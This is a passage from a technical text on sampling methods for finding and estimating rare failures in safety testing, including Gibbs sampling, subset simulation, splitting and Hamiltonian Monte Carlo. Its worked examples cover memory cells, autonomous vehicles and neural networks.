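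The sampler crosses again if the tester rotates the coordinates by 45° and redraws these two variables instead:

u = (x₀ + x₁)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₀)/√2

The variables u and v are again independent standard Gaussians, so the disturbance model is as easy to use as before. The system fails when |u| ≥ 4.24 + |v|. For any fixed v, the values of u that cause failure form two equally likely tails, so on average half of the updates of u move the sample to the other corner.

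The same rotation makes the original problem much harder to sample. The corners at (3, 3) and (−3, 3) become (4.24, 0) and (0, 4.24) in terms of u and v, so the chain would have to change both variables to move between them. It could cross from the right-hand corner only at points where x₁ is at least 9, and fewer than one failure in 10¹⁶ has an x₁ that large.

Polar coordinates work for both arrangements. At a fixed distance of 4.67 from the origin, the same as that of (3.3, 3.3), angles from 40° to 50° cause failure. Angles from 130° to 140° also cause failure in the original problem, as do angles from 220° to 230° in the diagonal one. The disturbance model gives every angle equal probability, so half of the angle updates change corner. However, the tester has to find a 10° interval on the circle, which takes about 36 evenly spaced runs.

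| Variables redrawn | Corners at (3, 3) and (−3, 3) | Corners at (3, 3) and (−3, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ and x₁ | Half of x₀ updates cross | Never crosses |
| u and v | Practically never crosses | Half of u updates cross |
| Distance and angle | Half of angle updates cross | Half of angle updates cross |

So whether the Gibbs sampler works depends on the choice of variables, and the right choice depends on where the failure modes are, which the tester is trying to find out. The tester can hedge by alternating between several sets of variables, or by using *hit-and-run* sampling, which picks a random direction for each update and redraws the position along that line. In the diagonal problem, about one hit-and-run update in a hundred from (3.3, 3.3) would reach the other corner. But with many coordinates, a random direction hardly ever points at another failure mode.

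Even with a single failure mode, the choice of variables affects how fast the chain moves. The drifting aircraft of the previous section fails when five random drops add up to at least 15 metres. If four drops are fixed, the fifth has to make up the rest of the 15 metres and rarely exceeds that by much. An update typically changes it by about 0.4 metres, while individual drops vary by about 0.9 metres among failures, so the chain takes several sweeps to become nearly independent of its starting point. If the tester instead redraws the total drop and four independent combinations of the drops that don't affect the total, each sweep produces an independent failure.

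### Gibbs sampling for memory cells

Chip designers have used Gibbs sampling to estimate how often memory cells fail. Static random-access memory (SRAM) stores each bit in a cell, a small circuit often made of six transistors. The disturbance here is random manufacturing variation in properties such as a transistor's oxide thickness or the voltage at which it switches on. In *Efficient High-Sigma Yield Analysis for High Dimensional Problems* (2014), Zhang, Ye and Wang treat these variations as independent standard Gaussians, like the coordinates in the two-corner problem. In their experiments, a cell fails when its read noise margin, a measure of its stability, falls below zero, which means it can lose its data. A processor may contain 48 million cells, so a failure probability of one in a million would mean an average of 48 faulty cells per chip.

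*Efficient SRAM failure rate prediction via Gibbs sampling* (2011) uses the sampler to prepare for importance sampling. A Gibbs chain explores the failure region by drawing from a sequence of one-dimensional distributions, and the method uses the resulting samples to find a distribution q close to p_F, which is ideal but unreachable. Ordinary importance sampling from q then estimates the failure probability, P_F. Each state of the chain is a combination of transistor variations that makes the cell fail, so it could serve as a test case, but the method uses these failures only to estimate P_F.

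The chain needs a failing point to start from, and the paper treats how that point is chosen as one of the issues that determine the method's efficiency and accuracy. The sampler also includes an optimisation engine to help explore the failure region. A common choice of starting point is the failure closest to the origin, which is the most likely failure when all the variables are standard Gaussians. A rival method, *minimum-norm importance sampling*, relies on that point alone. One version scatters test points uniformly over the space, selects the failing point nearest the origin, and uses a copy of p centred there as q.

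In the two-corner problem, a q centred on only one corner misses half the failure probability. A Gibbs chain that visits both corners would show that q needs two centres.

But fitting the width of q to the sampled failures can make the variance of the estimate infinite. In the two-corner problem, x₁ has a standard deviation of only about 0.27 among failures. A Gaussian that narrow would give far too little probability to failures with x₁ around 5, so their weights would be extremely large. When p is a standard Gaussian, the variance is infinite for any Gaussian q with a standard deviation of 0.71 or less. Moving the centre while keeping the width of p avoids the problem.

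On a commercial cell made with a 65-nanometre process, the Gibbs method ran 3 to 10 times faster than state-of-the-art techniques with no loss of accuracy. In a journal version, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2012) report a smaller speedup of 1.4 to 4.9 times on a 90-nanometre cell, when the 99% confidence interval had to be within 5% of the estimate. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 2,650 failures for that precision, or 2.65 billion simulations if one cell in a million fails. The comparison techniques were already specialised for rare failures, so even a small speedup over them is a large speedup over plain Monte Carlo.

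The journal version also lets the chain work in either Cartesian or spherical coordinates, which extend polar coordinates to many dimensions. In one of its experiments, the Gibbs method estimated the failure probability correctly when the traditional techniques failed.

Citing an earlier comparison, Zhang and colleagues write that Gibbs sampling, minimum-norm importance sampling and mixture importance sampling all need more than 2,000 circuit simulations for a problem with six variables. Their own method needs fewer than 300. The 2,000 figure is second-hand and comes from the developers of a competing method. Because it is only a lower limit shared by the three older methods, it does not show which of them needed the fewest simulations, so it is compatible with the speed-ups reported for Gibbs sampling.

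SRAM problems usually have between 6 and 24 variables. Zhang and colleagues also tested a cell with 17 variations in each of its six transistors, or 102 variables, and their method took no more than 3,500 simulations. With that many simulations, a Gibbs sampler that needs nine per variable would complete fewer than four sweeps.

For circuits with many variables, *Fast Statistical Analysis of Rare Failure Events for SRAM Circuits* (Sun, 2015) uses two other methods. Subset simulation reaches failure through a series of easier events and, in its standard form, also proposes changes one coordinate at a time. Scaled-sigma sampling widens the disturbance model until failures are common, then uses a formula to estimate the failure rate under the original model. *A Review of Bayesian Methods in Electronic Design Automation* (2023) includes both scaled-sigma sampling and Gibbs sampling among techniques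 for estimating rare failure rates.

### Metropolis steps within a Gibbs sweep

A tester can avoid the search for boundaries by replacing the exact draw with a single Metropolis–Hastings step on the same coordinate, a method called *Metropolis-within-Gibbs*. The tester proposes a new value for xᵢ, runs the simulator once and applies the usual acceptance rule. Each step leaves p_F unchanged, so a sweep of these steps does too. The method also works when p(xᵢ | the rest) has no convenient formula for drawing samples, because the acceptance rule uses only the ratio of two probabilities.

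Changing one coordinate at a time raises the acceptance rate. From (3.3, 3.3), a unit random-walk step in x₁ alone is accepted 22% of the time, compared with 6% when both coordinates move. But a unit step in x₀ is again too short to reach the other corner.

Drawing a fresh value from the disturbance model removes this limit. The chain then accepts any candidate that fails, as it does when whole sequences are drawn from p. In the original two-corner problem, a fresh x₀ lands in the opposite corner with probability 0.00135, or about once in 740 attempts. The sampler requires no step size or knowledge of the other corner.

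Fresh draws also work well when each coordinate of the disturbance matters only a little. Suppose failure depends on the sum of 400 standard Gaussian numbers and is as rare as the lunar lander's. If we replace one number in a typical failure with a fresh draw, the result is still a failure about 85% of the time. A sweep takes 400 runs, one ninth as many as with boundary searches, and replaces most of the numbers.

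But if the system could also fail when the sum is too low, the chain would never reach those failures, because a single number would have to change by about 195 standard deviations to take the sum from one threshold to the other. To reach them, the tester would have to redraw the sum itself or change many numbers together.

### Discrete events and traffic scenes

When a variable has only a few possible values, the tester can simulate all of them. The left-turn problem has seven possible driver events at each time step. To update one step, the tester holds the events at the other steps fixed, runs the six alternatives to the current event and keeps the events that end in a collision. If only the medium and hard speed-ups cause a collision, their probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 become 10/11 and 1/11. A sweep through ten time steps takes 60 runs and involves no boundaries. The same procedure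 works for one token, or word fragment, in a language model's input, though the list of alternatives is much longer.

Discrete chains can get stuck much as continuous ones do. Suppose the cars collide whenever the other driver speeds up hard at step 3 or step 5. If the chain has a hard speed-up at step 3 only, it can't remove that event without losing the collision. It first has to draw another one at step 5, which happens about once in 1,000 sweeps, or 60,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo draws a hard speed-up at step 5 about once in 1,000 runs, so here the Gibbs sampler is 60 times slower at finding the other kind of collision.

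A Metropolis–Hastings step that swaps the events at two time steps solves this. Every time step has the same event probabilities, so a swap leaves p(x) unchanged and the chain accepts it if the new sequence also ends in a collision. There are 45 pairs of time steps, so the chain would move the hard speed-up from step 3 to step 5 about once in 45 runs.

For vehicles, the disturbance can also include the scene in which a test begins, meaning the number of cars and their positions and speeds. These variables are dependent, since drivers slow down when the gap ahead is short. Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2016), in *Factor graph scene distributions for automotive safety analysis*, represent the distribution of scenes with a *factor graph*, which expresses the probability of a scene as a product of factors divided by a normalising constant. Each factor involves only a few variables. One factor might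 depend on a car's speed, for example, and another on the gap between two neighbouring cars. The model parameters and code are public in sisl's *2016_itsc_scenegen* (2016).

When the disturbance model is a factor graph, its part of a Gibbs update takes little computation. If the tester changes the speed of one car in a scene with twenty, only the factors that include that speed need recomputing. The other factors cancel, and so does the normalising constant, which would be hard to compute. Updates that use only the disturbance model produce ordinary traffic, most of it safe. To sample failures, the tester must also check whether each proposed scene leads to a collision. That depends on the whole scene, so each check requires a full simulator run.

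The choice of variables matters in traffic scenes too. Moving a car into the next lane while keeping its position along the road may put it on top of another car, and such a scene has probability zero. Changing the position first may make the car overlap a neighbour in its current lane. Redrawing lane and position together, as a *block*, lets the car move straight into a free gap. The sampler must then search a larger set of values, since five lanes and 100 positions make 500 combinations for a single car.

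## Reaching failure through a series of thresholds

A chain that targets the failure distribution must start at a failure. Lipkis and Agogino found one with reinforcement learning, and Eshra and Papakonstantinou used a separate search. A tester can also search with Markov chains by setting easier targets first. The first chains sample disturbances that bring the system slightly closer to failure than usual. The most dangerous disturbances become the starting points for the next chains, and this repeats until many of the samples cause failures. The repeated sampling also gives an estimate of P_F, which a single chain can't provide.

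### A product of larger probabilities

Choose falling thresholds t₁ > t₂ > … > t_m = 0 on the robustness, and let F_k be the set of disturbances with ρ(x) ≤ t_k. Each set lies inside the one before, and the last is the set of failures. The chance that a disturbance in F_{k−1} also lies in F_k is P(F_k)/P(F_{k−1}). When we multiply these ratios together, everything cancels except the final probability:

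P_F = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F_m | F_{m−1})

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) illustrates this with coin flips. Getting m heads in m flips is rare when m is large, but each further head has a chance of one half given the heads so far.

A failure probability of one in a million is the product of six factors of 0.1. Estimating one such factor to within 10% takes 900 independent samples, while estimating the whole probability directly to within 10% takes 100 million. Estimating the six factors separately therefore takes far fewer samples, although their errors combine.

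The difficulty is that the samples for each factor must come from the disturbance model restricted to the previous set:

p_k(x) = 1[ρ(x) ≤ t_k] · p(x) / P(F_k)

This is the definition of p_F with t_k in place of zero. The Metropolis–Hastings and Gibbs samplers work on it unchanged, except that they check whether a candidate's robustness is below t_k instead of whether the candidate fails.

Thresholds that are too far apart make each step a rare-event problem again, while thresholds that are too close together require many steps (*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, 2026). Wagner (2021), in *On efficient methods and error bounds for rare event estimation*, describes a smooth alternative whose intermediate targets never exclude a disturbance outright.

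### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published *subset simulation* in 2001 to estimate how likely tall buildings and bridges are to fail in earthquakes. The method sets its thresholds as it runs. The steps below use a population of N disturbances and keep one tenth of them at each threshold.

1. Draw N disturbances from p(x) and simulate them all.
2. Sort them by robustness and keep the tenth with the lowest values. Set the threshold halfway between the last disturbance kept and the first one dropped.
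3. Start a chain at each kept disturbance and make nine moves, rejecting any candidate whose robustness is above the threshold. The kept disturbances and the new states together make N again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the new population until at least a tenth of it fails.
5. Multiply 0.1 for each threshold set by the fraction of the last population that fails. The product is the estimate of P_F.

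A draw from p that lies in F₁ is also a draw from p restricted to F₁, so the chains in step 3 start in the distribution they are meant to sample. Beck and Zuev (2015) conclude in *Rare Event Simulation* that the chains need no burn-in.

The argument is exact only if the tester fixes the thresholds in advance. Subset simulation uses the same samples to set a threshold and to seed the chains beyond it. Botev and Kroese (2008), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Rare-event Probability Estimation, Combinatorial Optimization, and Counting*, treat samples from an adaptive run as only approximately correct. They choose the thresholds in a small pilot run, then start again with them fixed.

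The method also needs a robustness score that measures how close each run came to failure. If the simulator outputs only pass or fail, all the safe runs in the first population get the same score, and the tester has no basis for choosing which ones to keep.

### Au and Beck's componentwise move

An ordinary random walk changes every coordinate at once and then accepts or rejects the whole candidate, so it rarely accepts one in many dimensions. Au and Beck's move splits this decision into two steps and requires the coordinates of x to be independent under the disturbance model.

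1. For each coordinate x_i, propose a new value x_i′ by adding symmetric noise. Accept it with probability min(1, p(x_i′)/p(x_i)), and otherwise keep the old value.
2. Assemble the results into one candidate and simulate it. Move there if its robustness is at or below the threshold, and otherwise stay.

The first step uses only the disturbance model, so it takes almost no computation. The second needs one simulator run regardless of the number of coordinates, whereas a Metropolis-within-Gibbs sweep needs one run per coordinate.

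To see that the move is valid, write t(x′|x) for the probability that the first step turns x into x′. Each coordinate satisfies detailed balance with respect to its own distribution. Multiplying over the coordinates gives

p(x) t(x′|x) = p(x′) t(x|x′)

The target equals p divided by a constant everywhere in F_k, so the same equality holds for any two disturbances in F_k. When a candidate falls outside F_k, the chain stays where it is, so no probability moves. The restricted distribution is therefore stationary.

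With unit steps in 400 Gaussian coordinates, a joint random walk almost never moves. With the componentwise move, about 70% of the coordinates change, and the candidate still looks like an ordinary draw from p. As with the Crank–Nicolson move, the tester then has to check only the threshold. Even in the two-dimensional two-corner problem, a componentwise move from (3.3, 3.3) succeeds 23% of the time, compared with 6% for a joint unit step. In another 16% of componentwise moves, both coordinates keep their old values, so the tester can skip the simulation.

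The spread of the noise still matters, as in any random walk. Zuev suggests giving each coordinate's noise the same spread as the coordinate itself, or adjusting the spread at each threshold until the second step accepts 30% to 50% of candidates. He tests the method on the sum of 1,000 standard Gaussian numbers, where he can calculate the exact answer. Over 100 repetitions with 3,000 samples per threshold, subset simulation remained accurate for failure probabilities below 10⁻⁵, while plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs did not.

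### The two-corner problem in six stages

The two-corner problem has robustness ρ(x) = 3 − min(|x₀|, x₁) and an exact failure probability of 3.64 × 10⁻⁶. With N = 1,000, the first stage draws 1,000 pairs of standard Gaussian numbers. Each stage keeps the tenth of its samples with the lowest robustness. A first-stage draw at (−0.8, 2.0) has robustness 2.2, which is low enough to be kept. A draw at (2.5, 0.1) has robustness 2.9 and is discarded, even though its first coordinate is nearly extreme enough for failure.

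The exact Gaussian probabilities give the thresholds that a typical run would come close to.

| Stage | Disturbances sampled | New runs | Next threshold | Fraction below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 1,000 | 2.24 | 0.1 |
| 2 | ρ ≤ 2.24 | 900 | 1.53 | 0.1 |
| 3 | ρ ≤ 1.53 | 900 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 4 | ρ ≤ 0.99 | 900 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 5 | ρ ≤ 0.55 | 900 | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| 6 | ρ ≤ 0.16 | 900 | 0 (failure) | 0.364 |

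The estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.364, or 3.64 × 10⁻⁶, from 5,500 runs. Plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs has about a 2% chance of seeing any failures. The last population contains about 364 failures. They usually lie in both corners because the first 1,000 draws covered both sides, although a failure mode can be lost by chance between thresholds. Any of these failures can also be used to start a longer chain that targets p_F itself.

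If all the samples were independent, each factor of 0.1 would have a squared relative error of 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009, and the last factor would have 0.636/(1,000 × 0.364) = 0.0017. The squares of small independent relative errors add, so the total is 5 × 0.009 + 0.0017, or about 0.047, which corresponds to a relative error of 22%. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 5.9 million runs to reach the same error, roughly 1,100 times as many.

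### What correlation does to the error

The samples are not independent, because nine tenths of each later population come from chains of ten related states. In stage 6, the componentwise move with unit steps succeeds about 22% of the time. The 900 added entries therefore contain about 200 new disturbances, and the rest are repeats.

Beck and Zuev account for this by multiplying the squared error of each factor by 1 + γ, where γ measures the correlation within the chains. If the ten states of each chain were identical, γ would be 9. With well-chosen steps, γ is about 3 in practice, so 1,000 correlated samples give about the same accuracy as 250 independent ones.

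Stage 1 has no chains, so its squared error stays at 0.009. Applying the factor of 4 to the other five stages raises the total squared error from 0.047 to 0.16 and the relative error from 22% to 40%. Plain Monte Carlo would need 1.7 million runs for that precision, still about 300 times as many as subset simulation. To reduce the relative error to 10%, the tester would need 16,000 disturbances per stage and 88,000 runs in total, compared with 27 million runs for plain Monte Carlo.

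The stages can also affect one another, since the seeds for each stage come from the chains of the previous one. If the errors at every stage were in the same direction, we would have to add the errors directly instead of adding their squares, and the total error would rise from 40% to about 94%. Beck and Zuev report that numerical experiments agree well with adding the squares. A tester can check this by repeating the whole procedure and measuring how much the estimates vary, as Botev and Kroese do with ten runs.

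The advantage over plain sampling grows as failures become rarer. With γ = 3 and a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, Beck and Zuev's formula gives about 800 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. But the estimate can still be imprecise. In one of Zuev's examples, the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ and a run of 9,100 samples returns 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. He calls this quite close, and it is remarkable for so few samples, but it is 58% too high. An error of that size is normal, since the formula gives a typical error of about 63% for this run.

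### Gibbs updates between thresholds

Botev and Kroese move their samples with Gibbs updates instead of Metropolis steps. At each threshold, they resample the survivors with replacement, then redraw each coordinate in turn from its full conditional distribution. Neither operation changes the distribution, so with fixed thresholds each sample still follows the correct distribution, though the samples depend on one another.

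The test problem is a network of roads with 150 random lengths, and failure means that the shortest route is longer than 6. The network's structure determines exactly how short each road can be before it creates a route that is too short, so the full conditionals have a simple formula and the sampler does not have to search for boundaries. Over ten runs, the mean estimate was 5.92 × 10⁻⁸ with a relative error of 2.1%. Four importance sampling methods had errors between 15% and 106% with the same budget, and the worst gave an estimate about a third of the correct value.

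The paper reports 40,000 samples per threshold and 2.8 million in total, but seven iterations of 40,000 samples add up to only 280,000. Using 400,000 samples per threshold would match the reported total. It would also explain the small error, since estimating eight factors from 40,000 independent samples each would give an error of about 4%.

This success does not carry over directly to a simulator. Without a formula for the full conditionals, a boundary search that uses nine runs per coordinate would need 1,350 runs for each sample at each threshold.

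### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Splitting is older than subset simulation; Kahn and Harris described it in 1951 for estimating how many particles pass through a barrier. *Adaptive multilevel splitting* uses the same product formula, but in its usual form it discards only a small part of the population at each step. It replaces each discarded disturbance with a copy of a survivor and moves the copy with a Markov chain. The survivors stay where they are, and only the final state of each chain joins the population. *Approximating committor functions* (2026), which applies the method to molecular simulations, gives the factor for each step as one minus the fraction discarded.

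In the two-corner problem, discarding 10% of 1,000 disturbances at each step multiplies the estimated probability by 0.9, so reaching 3.64 × 10⁻⁶ takes about 119 steps. If a single move made each copy independent, this would take 12,900 runs and give a relative error of 11.5%, which is slightly more efficient than keeping a tenth at each step. But one move is rarely enough, and with 20 moves per copy the total rises to about 239,000 runs. Subset simulation with γ = 3 reaches the same precision in about 67,000.

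The terms "adaptive multilevel splitting" and "subset simulation" overlap in practice. Some versions of adaptive multilevel splitting discard 90% of the samples at each step and differ from subset simulation mainly in how they use the Markov chains.

For systems that run over time, testers can split the run itself instead of using Markov chains. Suppose the robustness in the left-turn simulation is the smallest gap between the cars, the threshold is 5 metres, and the gap first falls to 5 metres at step 6 of 10. The tester keeps the first six driver events and redraws the last four from p. The new run is certain to meet the threshold because its first six steps already include a gap of 5 metres. The simulator must save its complete state at each crossing to restart from there. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) uses this approach for communication networks, with thresholds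 fixed in advance.

Beck and Zuev compared the two approaches on a randomly disturbed version of the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of fluid convection. Failure meant leaving a bounded region within a time limit, so shorter limits made it rarer. Subset simulation with Markov chains worked even at the shortest limit, 5 time units, but run-splitting estimated a failure probability of zero for every limit below 12. This is possibly because redrawing the end of a run can't change a beginning that doesn't lead toward failure.

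### Image classifiers under random noise, 2018

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) was an early application to neural networks. Webb and colleagues estimated how often a random input from some range makes a network err, whereas *formal verification* tries to prove that no input in that range does. They kept a tenth of the population at each threshold, drew a full new population from the survivors, and moved every member with many Metropolis–Hastings steps.

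If a network never errs, the thresholds keep moving towards failure without ever reaching it, a problem that does not arise in the two-corner example. Their algorithm therefore stops and returns zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

The first test had the most reliable ground truth. It used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 claims about the network's behaviour could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found a violation for all 172 and returned zero for all 328. Plain Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ samples missed eight of the 172. Where violations were common enough for plain Monte Carlo to measure, the two methods' estimates agreed.

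A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds and a plain run about 3 minutes, but these times overstate splitting's advantage. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves each, every new threshold takes ten million evaluations of the network. If the moves made all the samples independent, an assumption that favors splitting, plain Monte Carlo would need less than four times as many evaluations as splitting for the same precision at a violation probability of 10⁻⁶, and about 12,000 times as many at 10⁻¹⁰.

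Webb and colleagues then added uniform random noise to every pixel of images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and estimated how often the noise changed the classifier's answer. Plain Monte Carlo with 5 × 10⁹ samples confirmed the estimates for strong noise, where errors are frequent. The estimates for weaker noise had no such check, and the evidence for them was that they stabilised as the chains grew longer. MNIST needed 250 moves per sample for acceptable accuracy and 1,000 for high accuracy, while CIFAR-10, with about four times as many inputs, needed more. The method also agreed with plain sampling on a much larger network with two million parameters.

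In these experiments, Webb and colleagues settled on keeping one tenth of the samples at each threshold. Keeping a larger fraction places the thresholds closer together and in theory reduces the variance, but they found that it introduced bias because the chains did not move far enough between thresholds.

The method also tracked a network's resistance to noise during training meant to protect it against noise of size 0.1. Resistance improved at size 0.2 but began to fall at size 0.3 after about 20 passes through the data. A yes-or-no verification method ran out of memory at these two larger sizes, so it could not have tracked the changes.

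Webb and colleagues caution that a low error probability offers little protection against an attacker, who can search for a bad input even if such inputs are rare.

### A driver-assistance system, 2019

The next year, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applied splitting to a complete commercial driving system, Comma AI's OpenPilot. OpenPilot is a highway driver-assistance system that combines camera-based neural networks with planning and control software. It had driven more than 10 million miles by then.

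Each test placed OpenPilot on a simulated highway with five other vehicles for up to ten seconds. The disturbance included the weather, the starting positions and speeds, and the behaviour of the other drivers, which came from a model trained on recorded highway traffic. Robustness was based on the shortest time to collision during the run, and a run counted as a failure if that time fell below 0.1 seconds. Failures therefore included some extremely close calls as well as crashes.

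Norden and colleagues ran splitting seven times with 450 initial samples and gave plain Monte Carlo the same number of simulations. Splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten for failures at the 0.1-second limit. Plain Monte Carlo was better for events with a probability above about one in a thousand.

The reference value came from roughly 160,000 plain simulations. At the estimated failure rate of one in 10,000, these would contain only about 16 failures, so the reference value is itself uncertain by about 25%. That is precise enough to check the order of magnitude of the splitting estimate, but not to detect a moderate bias.

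Norden and colleagues improved on this further by training a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that represents a probability distribution, on the failures that splitting had found and using it for importance sampling. This reduced the variance by a factor of about a hundred compared with plain Monte Carlo, even after they counted the runs spent on splitting.

The failures were also informative as test cases. They formed four groups, which differed in weather and in the vehicles' relative speeds. In some failures, direct sunlight blinded the camera. The vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software did not respond cautiously and accelerated into the car. Testing the two components separately would not have exposed the problem. The median likelihood of failures in rain was twice that of failures in sunlight, which gives engineers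 a reason to look at rain first.

Norden and colleagues converted the failure rate to one failure per 1,250 miles. That figure applies more to their simulation of the 2019 software than to OpenPilot on the road, because the simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot used, and left out the system that disengages OpenPilot when the driver stops paying attention. Norden and colleagues also acknowledge that splitting can't correct an inaccurate traffic model.

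### Recent uses

Subset simulation is still used for physical systems. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) applies it to power grids, using a stability margin instead of robustness and keeping a fixed fraction of the samples at each threshold.

Webb and colleagues had suggested that chains guided by gradients might need fewer moves than a random walk. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses such chains to estimate how often a small language model's top choice is a particular token, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The chains sample the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a token, instead of its input text. This gives them a continuous space to move in, but the probability distribution of the activations is unknown, so Parulekar and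 Liu fit one to observed activations. Any error in the fit carries over into the estimate, even if the thresholds work well.

Under a loss that penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the strongest existing method on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. Under a loss that penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias. The samples are activations, so to get a test case, a tester still has to find an input text that produces them.

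## Smoothed failure targets, gradients and probability estimates

Subset simulation approaches failure through a series of sharp thresholds, and each stage excludes any disturbance that doesn't meet its threshold. A *smoothed target* instead keeps every disturbance possible and gives more weight to those that come close to failure. A chain can then start from a safe run, and gradients can guide it towards failure. Smoothed targets also provide several ways to estimate P_F.

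### A target that allows safe runs

Let r(x) = max(0, ρ(x)) be the *shortfall* of a run, or how far it stayed from failure. Every failure has a shortfall of zero. The smoothed target is

q_β(x) = p(x) · exp(−β · r(x)) / Z(β)

Here Z(β) is the normalising constant, and β sets how heavily the target penalises safe runs. At β = 0 there is no penalty, so q_β equals the disturbance model p and Z(0) = 1. As β grows, the exponential factor shrinks towards zero for every safe run but stays at one for every failure. The target therefore approaches p_F and Z(β) approaches P_F.

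The table gives values for the two-corner problem, calculated from the Gaussian formulas.

| β | Z(β) | Share of samples that fail | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0004% | 3.17 |
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.006% | 2.62 |
| 2 | 0.0051 | 0.07% | 2.18 |
| 5 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 39% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 68% | 0.02 |
| No limit | 3.64 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 0 |

Since the factor is one for every failure, q_β weights failures in the same proportions as p. A tester can run a chain on q_β, discard the safe states and treat the rest as samples from p_F. At β = 10, 39% of the states remain.

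The chain can also start anywhere, including points such as (0, 0) where a chain that targets p_F could not start. Suppose it starts there with β = 5 and the candidate is (1, 1). The candidate is only 0.37 times as likely under the disturbance model, but its shortfall is 2 instead of 3, which multiplies the acceptance ratio by e⁵, or about 148, so the chain accepts the candidate.

When β is low, most runs test safe disturbances, but when it is high, the sampler again has trouble moving between failure modes. In the two-corner problem, the easiest route between the corners passes through (0, 0). The target's density there is 37% of its peak value at β = 2, 0.2% at β = 5, and less than a billionth at β = 10.

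### Langevin steps

A random walk on q_β still proposes steps in every direction equally. If the tester can compute the gradient of ρ, the proposal can lean towards failure. For a safe run, the gradient of the log target is

∇log q_β(x) = ∇log p(x) − β∇ρ(x)

The first term pulls x back towards ordinary disturbances and the second pushes it towards failure. For a failing run, only the first term remains. Without smoothing, there would be no gradient to follow among safe runs.

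A *Langevin* proposal takes a small step along this gradient and adds noise:

x′ = x + (ε²/2) · ∇log q_β(x) + ε · ξ

Here ξ is a standard Gaussian draw and ε is the step size. The steps from x to x′ and back are no longer equally likely, so the two g terms in the Metropolis–Hastings rule don't cancel. The sampler must also compute the gradient at x′ to calculate how likely the return step is.

If β = 5, ε = 0.5 and the chain is at (1, 2), the robustness is 2, and only raising x₀ would lower it. The gradient is (4, −2), so the candidates centre on (1.5, 1.75). The target is about 10.4 times as high at that point as at (1, 2), but the return step is only a ninth as likely as the step out. The acceptance ratio is therefore about 1.16, and the chain moves. Without the correction for the return step, the sampler would follow the gradient too strongly, and its samples would no longer have the distribution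 q_β.

### Hamiltonian steps

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* follows the gradient for many steps before it decides whether to accept. It treats x as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is −log q_β(x), so likely disturbances lie in the valleys. Each proposal begins by giving the ball a random momentum z, drawn from a standard Gaussian. The sampler then repeats three updates L times:

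1. z ← z + (ε/2) · ∇log q_β(x)
2. x ← x + ε · z
3. z ← z + (ε/2) · ∇log q_β(x), using the new x

The energy H is the height plus |z|²/2, and the sampler accepts the final position with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). An exact simulation would conserve H, so the sampler would accept every proposal. The three updates conserve H only approximately, and the acceptance step corrects for the error.

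This is a valid Metropolis–Hastings step because reversing the final momentum and running the updates again leads back to the starting point, and because the updates preserve volume in the space of positions and momenta. A rule that simply moved x along the gradient would distort volumes, and correcting for this would require second derivatives of the simulator.

With one step (L = 1), substituting the first update into the second gives the Langevin proposal. If p is a standard Gaussian and β = 0, exact Hamiltonian motion for a time t gives x′ = x · cos t + z · sin t, which is the Crank–Nicolson move with s = sin t. After a quarter turn (t = π/2), x′ is independent of x. With 400 coordinates and ε = 0.2, a quarter turn takes about eight steps, and the sampler accepts more than 90% of proposals. A random walk would need hundreds of steps to lose its dependence on the starting point.

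Just outside the failure region, the penalty pushes on the ball with a force of about β times the slope of ρ. With a slope of one, β = 100 and a step size of ε = 0.2, a single step changes the momentum by about 20, although each momentum component is typically about 1. The energy error is then large and the sampler rejects most proposals, so a sharper target (larger β) requires smaller steps.

### What a gradient costs

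The tester needs a simulator that can compute the derivative of ρ with respect to every coordinate of x. *Automatic differentiation* does this by applying the chain rule to each operation in the program, but every operation in the simulation, including those in the system under test, must have a derivative, which rules out lookup tables and discrete decisions. Estimating the gradient by changing one coordinate at a time takes an extra run per coordinate, or 400 extra runs per gradient in the lunar lander problem, where x has 400 coordinates.

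A tester can instead train a *surrogate*, a model that imitates the simulator with less computation, and differentiate it. An inaccurate surrogate gradient makes proposals worse, but it does not bias the samples as long as the acceptance step uses ρ from the real simulator.

The benefit of using gradients may be modest. In simulation studies that included multi-robot planning and power grid control, *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) found that gradient-based chains converged more than twice as fast as gradient-free ones when a differentiable simulator was available. If that speed-up is counted in steps, it would be cancelled out if computing each gradient takes several times as long as a plain simulation run.

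### Hamiltonian sampling of failure trajectories, 2023

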